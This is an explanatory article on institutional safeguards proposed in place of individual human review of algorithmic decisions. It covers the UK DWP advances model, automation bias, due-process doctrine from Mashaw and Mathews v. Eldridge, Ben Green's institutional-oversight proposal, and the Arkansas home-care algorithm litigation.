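# Institutional alternatives to individual human review of algorithmic decisions

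## Case-by-case human review and the safeguards proposed in its place

Public agencies and companies use algorithms to make or inform decisions about individuals, such as who gets a benefit payment, a job interview, bail, or a visit from a fraud investigator. These systems make mistakes, and some make more mistakes about one group than another. The usual legal answer is case-by-case review, in which a person checks the algorithm's result in a single case, before or after it takes effect, and may change it. Lawyers, social scientists and regulators have also proposed institutional safeguards, which are checks on whether and how an organisation uses an algorithm. The deployer is the agency or company that uses the algorithm, and the provider is whoever builds or sells it.

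In 2024–25, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used a machine-learning model to help select which requests for Universal Credit advances an employee would review. Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and an advance covers the wait before a claimant's first payment. The DWP paid out 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion. According to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department had trained the model on the outcomes of past advances to estimate the probability that a request was fraudulent. If the estimate was low and no other fraud control intervened, the money usually went out the same day. If it was high, a DWP employee looked at the available information and approved or declined the request before any payment. The employee did not see the risk score or know that the model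 had made the referral, and the department mixed in a control group of other requests so that a referral would not in itself signal fraud. Claimants can appeal a refusal in the ordinary way, according to the DWP's public register entry, also headed *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

The department calls the employee's decision the "ultimate safeguard", but its own statistics show why people dispute this. The model was 2.27 times as likely to flag a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. Once flagged, the two groups had about the same chance of refusal (a ratio of 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from 1), so a non-UK national was roughly 2.2 times as likely to be both flagged and refused. This could mean that fraudsters more often pose as non-UK nationals, or that employees and the model share a bias against non-UK nationals. The figures can't distinguish these explanations,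 because the department counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses the request. The result for claimants aged 55 to 65 is easier to interpret. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but employees refused them only 0.58 times as often once flagged, so reviewers were catching many bad referrals that the model continued to make.

The model's current status is unclear. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), wrote that the department does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which may or may not cover a model that refers payment requests to staff. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the department is testing another model, which picks existing claims for review, and has again promised that staff will make every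 decision.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, but where one applies the person can still ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. Read literally, "solely" excludes any decision in which an employee has the final say, as with a flagged advance. Regulators have tried to close that gap. The EU's former data protection working party wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner says that rubber-stamping an automated decision does not exempt it. Neither gives a test for telling a real review from a token one.

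The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 obliges the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Article 26 obliges the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), believe Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also think the duty is awkwardly placed, because the provider controls the interface and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, staffing and training. The text never mentions the bias among the deployer's duties, and they argue that courts should interpret those duties as covering it.

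### Doubts about the human check

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. It can lead people to fail to act because the system gave no alert, or to act on bad advice despite evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022), which surveys 41 policies and the research on reviewers, reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged about three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. It also cites findings that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify, which suggests that a legal duty to make people aware of it may not work well. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a tool that scores reports of neglect. People can also override good advice.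 American judges have often departed from recommendations to release defendants, and have done so more punitively for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

Hiding the score, as the DWP does, is a sensible defence against automation bias, and probably a better one than a warning on the screen. Someone who suspects the bias in their own case will still find it hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision almost never reveals the bias, since a reviewer who agrees with the machine may simply have thought it was right. Showing the bias takes many decisions, or an expert who examines the working conditions and evidence such as time stamps.

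Time stamps matter because even a sceptical reviewer may lack the time to act on their doubts. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload and task complexity among the causes of automation bias. Reviewers can also lack authority. A DWP employee can approve the advance of a 60-year-old whom the model wrongly flagged, but cannot undo the referral or control whether the model flags the next one. For advances the harm is small, a median delay of one day. It can be larger when the review itself is the burden. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the DWP's Universal Credit reviews, says that only 21 per cent of them find a payment error, though this figure covers the whole review programme and does not measure the new model. Green notes that a right to request human review afterwards depends on the person already harmed knowing about it and having the means to use it.

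Human review can also misdirect blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Green's example is Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had conceded that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green acknowledges that the officers did poor work, but objects that the people who chose the tool, knowing how it performed, were not held accountable.

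The main motivation for the alternatives is the worry that human review gives false assurance. Green argues that a promise of human review makes officials and the public comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. He applies this argument to *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required written warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may only accompany sentences judges would have reached anyway, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. In his view, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to put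 before a judge at all.

The DWP's conduct partly fits the pattern. When the department explained in 2025 why it would keep the advances model running, it put safeguards first, "crucially that a human always reviews the evidence and makes a decision". Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that a spokesperson responded similarly to a Guardian report on the system, saying the tool "does not replace human judgement". But the department also gave other reasons, including that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection, and it promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities. Green's argument is an inference. Officials do cite human review when they defend a system, but it is much harder to show that they would have dropped the system without it. The DWP's planned correction came from adding up a year's requests,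 which no employee handling one request could have done.

### The alternatives

Several proposals and existing practices try to put a check at that higher level:

- Green would have an agency publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision, and that its reviewers can really oversee it, and then wait for public approval before using it.
- Laux proposes institutionalised distrust, meaning oversight bodies built on the assumption that their members may be incompetent or badly motivated.
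- An impact assessment is a written examination of an algorithm's purpose, risks and safeguards before use, which the deployer often carries out itself; some governments also keep a public register of the algorithms they run.
- In some American cities the police need a vote of the elected council before they acquire or use surveillance technology.
- Pre-market approval, the rule for medicines, keeps a product off the market until a regulator has examined the evidence and agreed.
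- A court can rule that a whole system is unlawful and set the conditions on which the state may use it, if it may use it at all.
- An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can look behind a single complaint to the system that caused it, but usually can only recommend changes.
- A group complaint or lawsuit lets many affected people, or an association acting for them, challenge a pattern that would be invisible in any one case.

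The proposed safeguards differ in who does the checking, when they do it, and whether they can stop the system. A council that votes before a purchase can refuse it, while an ombudsman gets involved after the harm and has to rely on persuasion. The outside scrutiny of the advances model was relatively weak on all three counts. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which watches over the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reported on concerns that the model discriminated by nationality. The model was already in use when the IMA checked it. The IMA satisfied itself that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, partly from classified data that it could not publish, and took no further action. That finding is compatible with the 2.27 ratio, since a model can flag one nationality more often through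 other traits associated with it. The IMA was also reassured by the DWP's fairness assessment and published register entry, both of which are the department's own accounts.

Early review can miss problems that arise when a process later changes. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, matched Child Benefit records against travel data to find claimants who had left the country, and a 2024 pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in wrong payments. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC dropped an early check against payroll records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that HMRC had suspended 23,794 claimants by October and that the rollout cut off more than 8,000 eligible people without warning. Anyone who had approved the scheme based on the pilot would have approved a different process from the one that caused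 this harm. Approval covers only the process the approver saw, unless the approver must review it again when it changes.

### Kinds of evidence

The alternatives are supported by different kinds of evidence. Legal argument, such as Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14, can establish what a rule requires and where it leaves a gap, but not whether following the rule would help. Experiments and pilots can test that by giving reviewers cases with known answers and counting the errors they catch, though they usually involve volunteers or simulated decisions and lack the caseload of a benefits office.

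Filed impact assessments and register entries show what a deployer is willing to state in public, which is sometimes very little. In its register entry for the advances model, the DWP withheld the scale of use, the architecture and nearly everything about the data, citing the law enforcement exemption in freedom of information law. It entered "N/A" under required training, which may be reasonable for staff who don't know the model exists but gives an outsider no information about how well they review. The department itself also lacks some of the facts an evaluator would want. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, put the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected. He added that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries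 to measure how many requests are fraudulent, so it infers the level from wider statistics.

Voting records show whether a body with the power to refuse ever uses it, but not which proposals officials withdrew or never made because they expected to lose. Medicines regulators have decades of experience with approval before use, which no algorithm regulator has yet, but the analogy is limited because software, unlike a pill, often changes after approval. Judgments contain facts that opposing parties have contested, but only for disputes that someone had the money and legal standing to bring. Official investigators can read internal files, which allowed the National Audit Office to report that HMRC took key decisions without a formal risk assessment. However, they tend to investigate where something has already gone wrong, so their reports are a poor guide to how often systems fail.

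## The argument for checking the system instead of the single decision

American lawyers were already arguing about the idea of checking a whole system in the early 1970s, when clerks rather than algorithms made the decisions. The dispute concerned due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will follow a fair procedure before it takes away a person's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare officials had to offer recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The theory was that people who can see and answer the evidence against them will expose the officials' mistakes.

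### Quality control as due process

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied benefits agencies, wrote in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that hearings presuppose an assertive person who understands the benefit rules and can gather and present evidence, or who can get help from someone with those skills. Few welfare claimants fit that description. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) cites a 1965 study of several hundred people whom welfare offices had refused aid. Only two knew enough about hearings to use one.

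Mashaw wanted the agency to look for its own errors. He had already outlined how in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. The agency would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, continually audit its decisions against them, and respond to recurring mistakes with training, money or extra staff. Such audits also protect people who never complain. In 1975 Henry Friendly, a federal judge who shared Mashaw's doubts about hearings, proposed instead that decision-makers gather the facts themselves rather than wait for the parties to present them, but this would still check one case at a time.

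Case-by-case checking can miss many errors even when lawyers do it. Since 2015, staff attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court have read proposed default judgments (rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit) in some types of debt case. According to Marcus and colleagues, a later study found that more than 10 per cent of the judgments had legal defects that should have blocked them or materially reduced the sum. Another 30 per cent had flaws serious enough to require refiling or amendment. The study doesn't show how many bad judgments the attorneys stopped, so it is evidence that they miss errors but not that their review is useless.

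### The Mathews test

The case that still governs American due process came two years after Mashaw's article. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, as the Supreme Court recounted, he returned a questionnaire to the state agency that monitored his condition. The agency decided that he no longer qualified, and he sued for a hearing before the payments stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against him and told judges to weigh three factors:

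1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

In Eldridge's case, a hearing after his benefits ended was enough to satisfy due process. The encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* notes that a claimant who won at that hearing received full back payment.

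In principle, the *Mathews* test suits Mashaw's argument well because it considers the risk of error and the value of reducing it, and an audit might reduce that risk more than a hearing would. Marcus and colleagues argue that nothing in *Mathews* rules out such safeguards. But judges have mostly used the test to decide how many features of a trial an agency must copy. The Supreme Court came closest to going further in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a case about a father jailed for not paying child support. The Court held that he had no right to a free lawyer, but that jailing a parent may be unconstitutional if the state provides no substitute safeguards. So the management side of due process is still mainly a theory of good administration, and a claimant can't count on a court to enforce it.

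### From clerks to computers

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that automation weakens hearings further. Hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right, so automation bias affects the appeal as well as the original decision. Programmers also inevitably change a rule when they turn it into code, and neither the public nor the courts can review the change. A coding mistake can affect everyone in the same position, while each hearing officer sees only one case.

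Citron thought the *Mathews* test poorly suited to judging whether a system should be examined, because the examination has a high fixed cost while its benefit builds up across many corrected decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that the examination costs $500,000 and a wrongful refusal costs each claimant $2,000. The examination costs far more than a single claimant stands to lose, but if it finds a fault that would have caused 1,000 wrongful refusals, it saves claimants $2 million. Her remedy in *Technological Due Process* includes a form of quality control that could "partially replace" adversarial hearings.

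In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames and colleagues (2020) examine three agencies that decide enormous numbers of claims for disability benefits, immigration and veterans' benefits. They describe a trade-off between the quantity and quality of decisions. Under *Mathews*, a higher risk of error seems to call for more procedure. But an overloaded agency that has to hold more hearings may spend less time on each, which raises the risk again. This makes quality assurance attractive, and many agencies have adopted it, but Ames and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody knew how well those programmes worked.

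The legal scholar Aziz Huq, also writing in 2020, asked whether people should have a right to a human decision. He considered four grounds for one: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he accepts that automated decisions go wrong but wants "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", unless there is reason to think machine errors are harder to repair than human ones. He concedes that some decisions may not suit machines.

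Huq prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision over a right to a human one. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people it gives a 20 per cent risk of fraud have committed fraud. Nobody can check that from one case, so such a right needs evidence about the whole tool. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, which presents the argument to general readers, adds that appeals can make things worse. If wealthy parents are the ones who contest their children's correctly low grades, and fallible reviewers raise them, more grades end up wrong.

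### The arithmetic of appeals

An invented example shows why the argument appeals to people who run large systems. An agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, which is 10,000 errors. If 5 per cent of the people it wrongs appeal and 60 per cent of those 500 appeals succeed, 300 errors are corrected. If the agency instead finds a recurring mistake and cuts its error rate to 9 per cent, it prevents 1,000 errors. For appeals to match that at the same success rate, about one in six of the people wronged would have to appeal.

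To include Psyche's worry, suppose that 900 people whose decisions were correct also appeal, and that their reviews are again right 60 per cent of the time. The reviewers wrongly reverse 360 decisions, so the appeals create more errors than they fix.

Whether 5 per cent is realistic depends on the programme. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that federal courts review about 3 per cent of decisions by Social Security's administrative judges and about 0.03 per cent of decisions by the Medicare appeals office. These figures show how few cases reach a court, but they can't replace the invented 5 per cent because they are shares of all decisions, right and wrong, at a late stage.

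The example also treats every error as equally bad and ignores what it costs to prevent one. Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, tried to put numbers on both. A disability claim was worth about $30,000 on average and cost less than $500 to decide, so a one-point gain in accuracy seemed to justify a 60 per cent rise in administrative spending. He distrusted this result because a benefit payment only moves money from taxpayers to a claimant. The value of a correct decision therefore depends on how much more good the money does for one than for the other. Wrongly refusing a severely disabled person does great harm, whereas in a borderline case either answer may be defensible. On that view, the 300 corrected appeals could be worth more than the 1,000 prevented errors, if the appeals corrected obvious injustices and the prevented errors were close calls.

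It also matters whether a sample of decisions is audited before or after payment starts. Mashaw compared the two in an example of his own, also with 100,000 cases. He supposed that the earlier audit would prevent 1,000 more errors, which at an average of 60 months of benefit each comes to 60,000 months of wrong payments. Holding up 5 per cent of cases for three months adds at most 15,000 months of waiting. The earlier audit is therefore better unless a month's wait does more than four times the harm of a month's wrong payment. The Social Security hearings office audited afterwards anyway. Mashaw suspected that it did not want to impose more delay on people who had already waited long enough for a hearing.

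### Averages and exceptions

A lower average error rate can still leave some people worse off. Suppose the agency in the first example reaches 9 per cent by cutting the error rate to 8 per cent for 90,000 people, while the rate for the other 10,000 rises to 18 per cent. The agency makes 1,000 fewer errors, but one person in ten is now nearly twice as likely to be wronged. Publishing error rates by group would reveal this only if someone had thought to measure the right group. Calibration doesn't prevent it either. Among people with a perfectly calibrated 20 per cent risk score, there are still four honest people for every fraudster, and the score's average accuracy doesn't help an honest person whose payment the agency has stopped.

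The other objection is that no rule can foresee every case. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparison to or generalisation from earlier ones. This seems right under that definition, since predictive models work by generalising from earlier cases, and a better model just generalises better. Solove and Matsumi (2024) also dispute the claim that machines should take over because people decide badly. They argue that automated decisions rely on what can be counted, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision.

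However, Binns's argument shows that a human could do individual justice, but not that a particular reviewer with a queue of cases does. Solove and Matsumi themselves say that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, and Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it for the same reason.

The Social Security Administration faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, without any machine learning. Its judges granted benefits at very different rates. Mashaw discussed one remedy, a grid that would sort claimants by age, education, work experience and remaining capacity for work, and give a fixed answer for each combination. It would have made decisions far more consistent, but a claimant's benefit could have depended on being 45 rather than 44. He noted that it would also contradict the ideal of individualised decisions. The agency adopted a looser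 grid and gave its decision-makers many ways to depart from it.

### Combining the two checks

The obvious response to that compromise is to do both. If the agency in the invented example cuts its error rate to 9 per cent and keeps its appeals, 9,000 people are wronged, 450 of them appeal and 270 win. That leaves 8,730 uncorrected errors, compared with 9,700 if the agency relies on appeals alone and 9,000 if it abolishes them. ACUS's *Recommendation 2021-10 (Quality Assurance)* (2021) says that agencies often use quality assurance to supplement appeals, and that correcting individual cases isn't the main purpose of quality assurance. Auditors can also use appeals to decide where to look, because a cluster of successful appeals on one issue is a sign that the rule or the code is wrong.

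Choosing which cases deserve a person's full attention is harder. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations: how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm it could do. These could help an agency send unusual, doubtful or dangerous cases to a reviewer with enough time to think. But a model can give a wrong result with high confidence for the kind of person absent from its training data, so people would still need a right to ask for review in cases the agency doesn't pick out.

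### Questions the theory leaves open

Some of the disagreement is about values, which no calculation can settle. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticized the *Mathews* test for focusing on technique and neglecting the purpose of due process. If that purpose is accuracy, a good audit could replace many hearings, but if people are also owed a chance to speak and to hear reasons, an audit can't replace a hearing even when it prevents more errors.

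Mashaw warned that an agency could bias its own quality control. Federal reviews of some state disability decisions had found 20 per cent more errors in refusals than in awards. If an agency audited only awards, perhaps because politicians worry about waste, its staff would learn to refuse more people, even where refusals already had more errors. Mashaw had once expected judges to prevent this, but by 1980 he was less sure. He imagined an independent "super-bureau" that would monitor benefits agencies, hear complaints about their systems and give them binding advice, though he called the idea rudimentary and had no specific proposal.

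Finally, all the arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which decisions are wrong. An employee's mistaken refusal counts as a success for the DWP's advances model. Sending a random set of cases to people for comparison gives a better measure. But in close cases, as Mashaw observed of disability claims, errors may be impossible to identify reliably, and two careful reviewers may disagree without either having made a mistake.

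## Requiring an agency to justify an algorithm and win public approval

Mashaw's audits look for mistakes in decisions an agency is already making. Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm and win public approval before using it. He calls this institutional oversight. It would replace human oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms, though people could still review individual cases.

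### What existing policies ask of reviewers

The proposal grew out of Green's survey of 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green sorts them by the kind of oversight they prescribe:

- Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Others let an algorithm advise an official but insist that the official stay free to depart from the advice, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *Loomis*.
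- Others require "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that the reviewer understands the algorithm, can override it and doesn't rely on it too much.

Green thinks that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. Discretion, for example, helps only if officials depart from the algorithm in the right cases. Explaining the algorithm to reviewers is a common way to make their involvement meaningful, but it has a mixed record. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, by the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026), cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, for instance when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided.

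The second flaw depends on the first. If reviewers reliably caught an algorithm's errors, a legislature would be right to feel reassured by them. Green's objection is therefore weak wherever reviewers have been shown to do well. His proposal allows for such cases by requiring the agency to show that its reviewers do well.

### The written justification

The agency's report would first address whether an algorithm should be used for this purpose at all. Green wants some uses prohibited, because an accurate tool can violate people's rights even when a human reviews its decisions. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses, including certain forms of social scoring.

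If the use is permissible, the agency has to say how much discretion the decision needs. Some decisions apply the same criteria to everyone, such as whether a claimant's income is below a limit. Others depend on circumstances that nobody could list in advance, such as whether a parent had a good excuse for missing a hearing. An algorithm is much better suited to checking income than to judging the excuse because, as Binns argues, it generalises from earlier cases.

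The agency must also show that the algorithm is trustworthy, meaning roughly that it predicts what the agency cares about, accurately enough and without unfair differences between groups. Together the answers on discretion and trustworthiness produce four situations:

| | Trustworthy algorithm | Untrustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needs little discretion | The agency may automate it | The agency should not use the algorithm |
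| Decision needs much discretion | A person decides, and may use the algorithm if tests show that the combination works | A person decides without the algorithm |

The right-hand column departs furthest from current practice. Many existing policies tolerate an unreliable tool as long as a person makes the final decision. Green would reject the tool, because he doesn't believe the person can reliably make up for its faults. The table simplifies, since both discretion and trustworthiness are matters of degree. An agency that wants to automate also has a motive to describe its decision as routine.

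### Evidence that people can oversee the algorithm

An agency in the lower left cell still has to prove that its reviewers improve the results. Green wants it to gather the evidence in steps, starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are cheap and can expose a bad design early. Some volunteers judge cases with the algorithm's advice and others judge without it. The cases have known answers, so researchers can count how often each group is right.

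Designs that survive would then be tested with the practitioners who would use the tool, since their professional knowledge and habits may change the result. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes one such test in medicine, a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

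Once the tool is in use, the agency would keep monitoring it, including how often staff override it and with what effect. In an article for The Hill, Green called for continuous monitoring to check that an algorithm produces the intended outcomes. The override rate alone is hard to interpret, because a 98 per cent acceptance rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that staff have stopped checking. To tell which, the agency has to re-examine a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations.

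Monitoring may matter more than the sequence suggests. Spatola reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from a system relied on it more over time and missed even obvious errors when it went wrong. A one-afternoon experiment would probably miss this effect and overstate how well reviewers will perform after a year. He recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

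### Public review and approval

The agency would then publish its justification, and it could not adopt the algorithm until the proposal passed democratic review. Green suggests two existing models for this review. One is a city council vote, which some American councils already hold on surveillance technology. The other is notice and comment, the ordinary procedure for making federal regulations. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments and explain its final rule. A court can strike down a rule if the agency skipped these steps.

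These models give the public different amounts of power. A council can reject an algorithm, but under notice and comment the agency makes the final decision, and it may go ahead even if nearly every comment is hostile, as long as it answers the serious objections. That is public review, but hardly public approval. For a federal algorithm, something closer to approval would require a vote in Congress, which would be impractical for hundreds of tools.

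The data scientist Eli Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that some government software should already go through notice and comment. His clearest example is the risk assessment tool of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains immigrants. ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, and one study estimated that this halved releases. No regulation changed, so the public had no chance to comment. Talbert would treat software as a rule when officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, when its design limits the lawful reasoning they can use, and when its output becomes part of the record that a court reviews.

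His test is narrower than Green's. It would not cover minor changes to an interface, and probably not a tool that only suggests the order in which to review cases. But it would not require a new statute if courts were willing to read the existing one his way.

### A benefits tool goes through the process

Suppose a county pays rent support to 50,000 households and its investigators can visit 1,000 of them a year to look for overpayments. A company offers a tool that ranks all the claims by risk.

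The county's report would first separate choosing whom to visit, which needs fairly little discretion, from stopping a family's rent support, which needs a lot because a discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. So the tool might rank claims automatically, while an investigator would decide what to do after the visit. The proposal would fail here if the company's score used legally prohibited data, or if the county wanted a high score to stop payments automatically.

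To test trustworthiness, the county takes 5,000 past claims, chosen at random, that its auditors have checked thoroughly. They found overpayments in 200, or 4 per cent. Among the 500 claims that the tool ranks highest there are 80, or 16 per cent, so the tool finds four times as many as random selection. But 200 of those 500 claimants are disabled, and only eight of the 200 were overpaid. For disabled people the tool is no better than a lottery. The county discovers that the tool treats frequent changes in household costs as suspicious, and disabled people's care costs change often. It asks the company for a version without that input:

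| Among the 500 highest-ranked claims | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with an overpayment | 80 | 64 |
| Disabled claimants with no overpayment | 192 | 69 |
| Other claimants with no overpayment | 228 | 367 |

The revised version still does three times as well as chance. If the company did not allow the test, or if the tool did no better than the investigators' existing methods, the county's justification would fail, whatever it promised about human review.

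Next the county tests its investigators by having them read files of claimants who the auditors know did nothing wrong. The investigators recommend stopping payment in 6 of 100 cases when they can't see the score, and in 15 of 100 when they see a high score. The county therefore hides the score and mixes randomly chosen claims into the visits, much as the DWP does with advances. If the investigators had needed the score to do their work, this result would have defeated the proposal.

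The council then holds a hearing. Tenants' groups point out that the revised tool still sends investigators to more than six innocent households for every overpaid one, and that visits frighten people. The council could accept all the county's figures and still vote no. If it votes yes, the random visits will show whether the tool keeps its advantage. If the tool's hit rate fell from 13 to 5 per cent after a year, the county would have no good reason to keep using it.

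### Who judges the evidence, and by what standard

The example assumes a county that looks for its own mistakes. In practice the agency and the vendor would choose the test cases, run the experiments and write the report, and both usually want the project to go ahead. Councillors may not notice the problems. If the county tested 100 files with the score and 100 without, the gap between 6 and 15 wrong recommendations would be only about two standard errors, barely enough to rule out chance. With half as many files and the same error rates, a vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant effect". Publication helps only if someone outside has the skill and time to read the report. This is a reason to add a specialist body, as *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) proposes for courts, where judges may lack full control over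 the systems they are supposed to supervise.

Better statistics wouldn't settle what counts as an improvement. Laux approves of much in Green's demand for evidence where workable benchmarks exist, such as the number of deaths or injuries. He objects that for fundamental rights, people must first agree on what a good outcome is, and that a written justification can make the answer seem more certain than it is. The county's revised version spares 123 innocent disabled people, but it exposes 139 more innocent people without disabilities and finds 16 fewer overpayments. No experiment can determine which version is fairer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harms occur and how severe they are, including any harms that the human intervention adds. That definition is sensible, but the county would still have to decide how to weigh one group's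 harm against another's.

Green's answer is presumably the public vote, which exists to settle questions of value. The vote can do this if the report sets out the choice, as the table does, but not if the report gives one overall accuracy figure and calls the tool fair.

A fair test would also put the existing process through the same scrutiny as the algorithm. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) warns against calling for human oversight just because AI is unreliable, without checking whether human involvement improves the outcome. Green would agree, but the warning applies to his proposal too. If the county's investigators now choose households based on hunches and anonymous tips, rejecting a flawed tool leaves in place a process that nobody has had to justify.

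### Small agencies and majorities

Good evidence is expensive, and its cost barely depends on the size of the agency. If the experiments cost $150,000, an agency with two million claims pays 7.5 cents a claim, while one with 2,000 claims pays $75. Small agencies could share the laboratory results for a common product, but they couldn't so easily share the tests on practitioners, because workload and training differ from office to office. It is reasonable to argue that an agency too small to test a fraud score is too small to use it safely, but the same rule would be harsher on a small office that wants a simple tool to find people who are missing out on benefits. Matching the amount of evidence required to the possible harm would help, though it gives agencies another judgement they could bias in their own favour.

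A vote does little to protect people the majority dislikes or doesn't think about. Benefit claimants are usually a minority, and many foreign nationals can't vote in national elections. A council could read that a tool wrongly flags migrants twice as often as citizens and approve it because it saves money. Green's red lines are the part of the proposal best able to prevent this, but only if a law or constitution stops the voting body from changing or overriding them. Publishing error rates by group would also give the losing side evidence for a discrimination claim.

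### Systems already in use, and enforcement

Green designed the process for algorithms that an agency wants to adopt, and he says much less about how anyone would enforce it. A dispute in Arkansas shows what can happen when a court enforces a similar requirement after an agency has already adopted an algorithm. The state's Department of Human Services replaced nurses' assessments with an algorithm that set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. According to Justia's summary of one of the rulings, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the claimants alleged that the change cut their hours by 43 per cent on average. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

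In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had given too little public notice before it began using the algorithm in 2016, and barred its use until the department adopted a proper rule. *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reported that the department responded with an emergency rule, which a legislative committee approved the same week. State law allows such rules without public notice if there is "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or to comply with federal law. *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018), in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, quoted the claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, as saying there was "no emergency except that DHS wants there to be one".

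Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt of court. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two because the emergency rule complied with Griffen's order. By April 2019 the department had adopted a new rule and Griffen's court had lifted the ban, so Justice Womack (2019) dismissed the remaining appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

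The public notice requirement took a harmful system out of use when claimants had a lawyer to invoke it. But this came about two years after the launch, and the May 2018 order was based on notice, not on whether the formula gave people enough care. The ban also created a backlog of 870 unprocessed applications, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, and another 1,360 people were due for an annual assessment. A law based on Green's proposal would need a narrow emergency exception. It would also need a fallback for people who depend on the system while it is off, which in Arkansas could have been the nurses.

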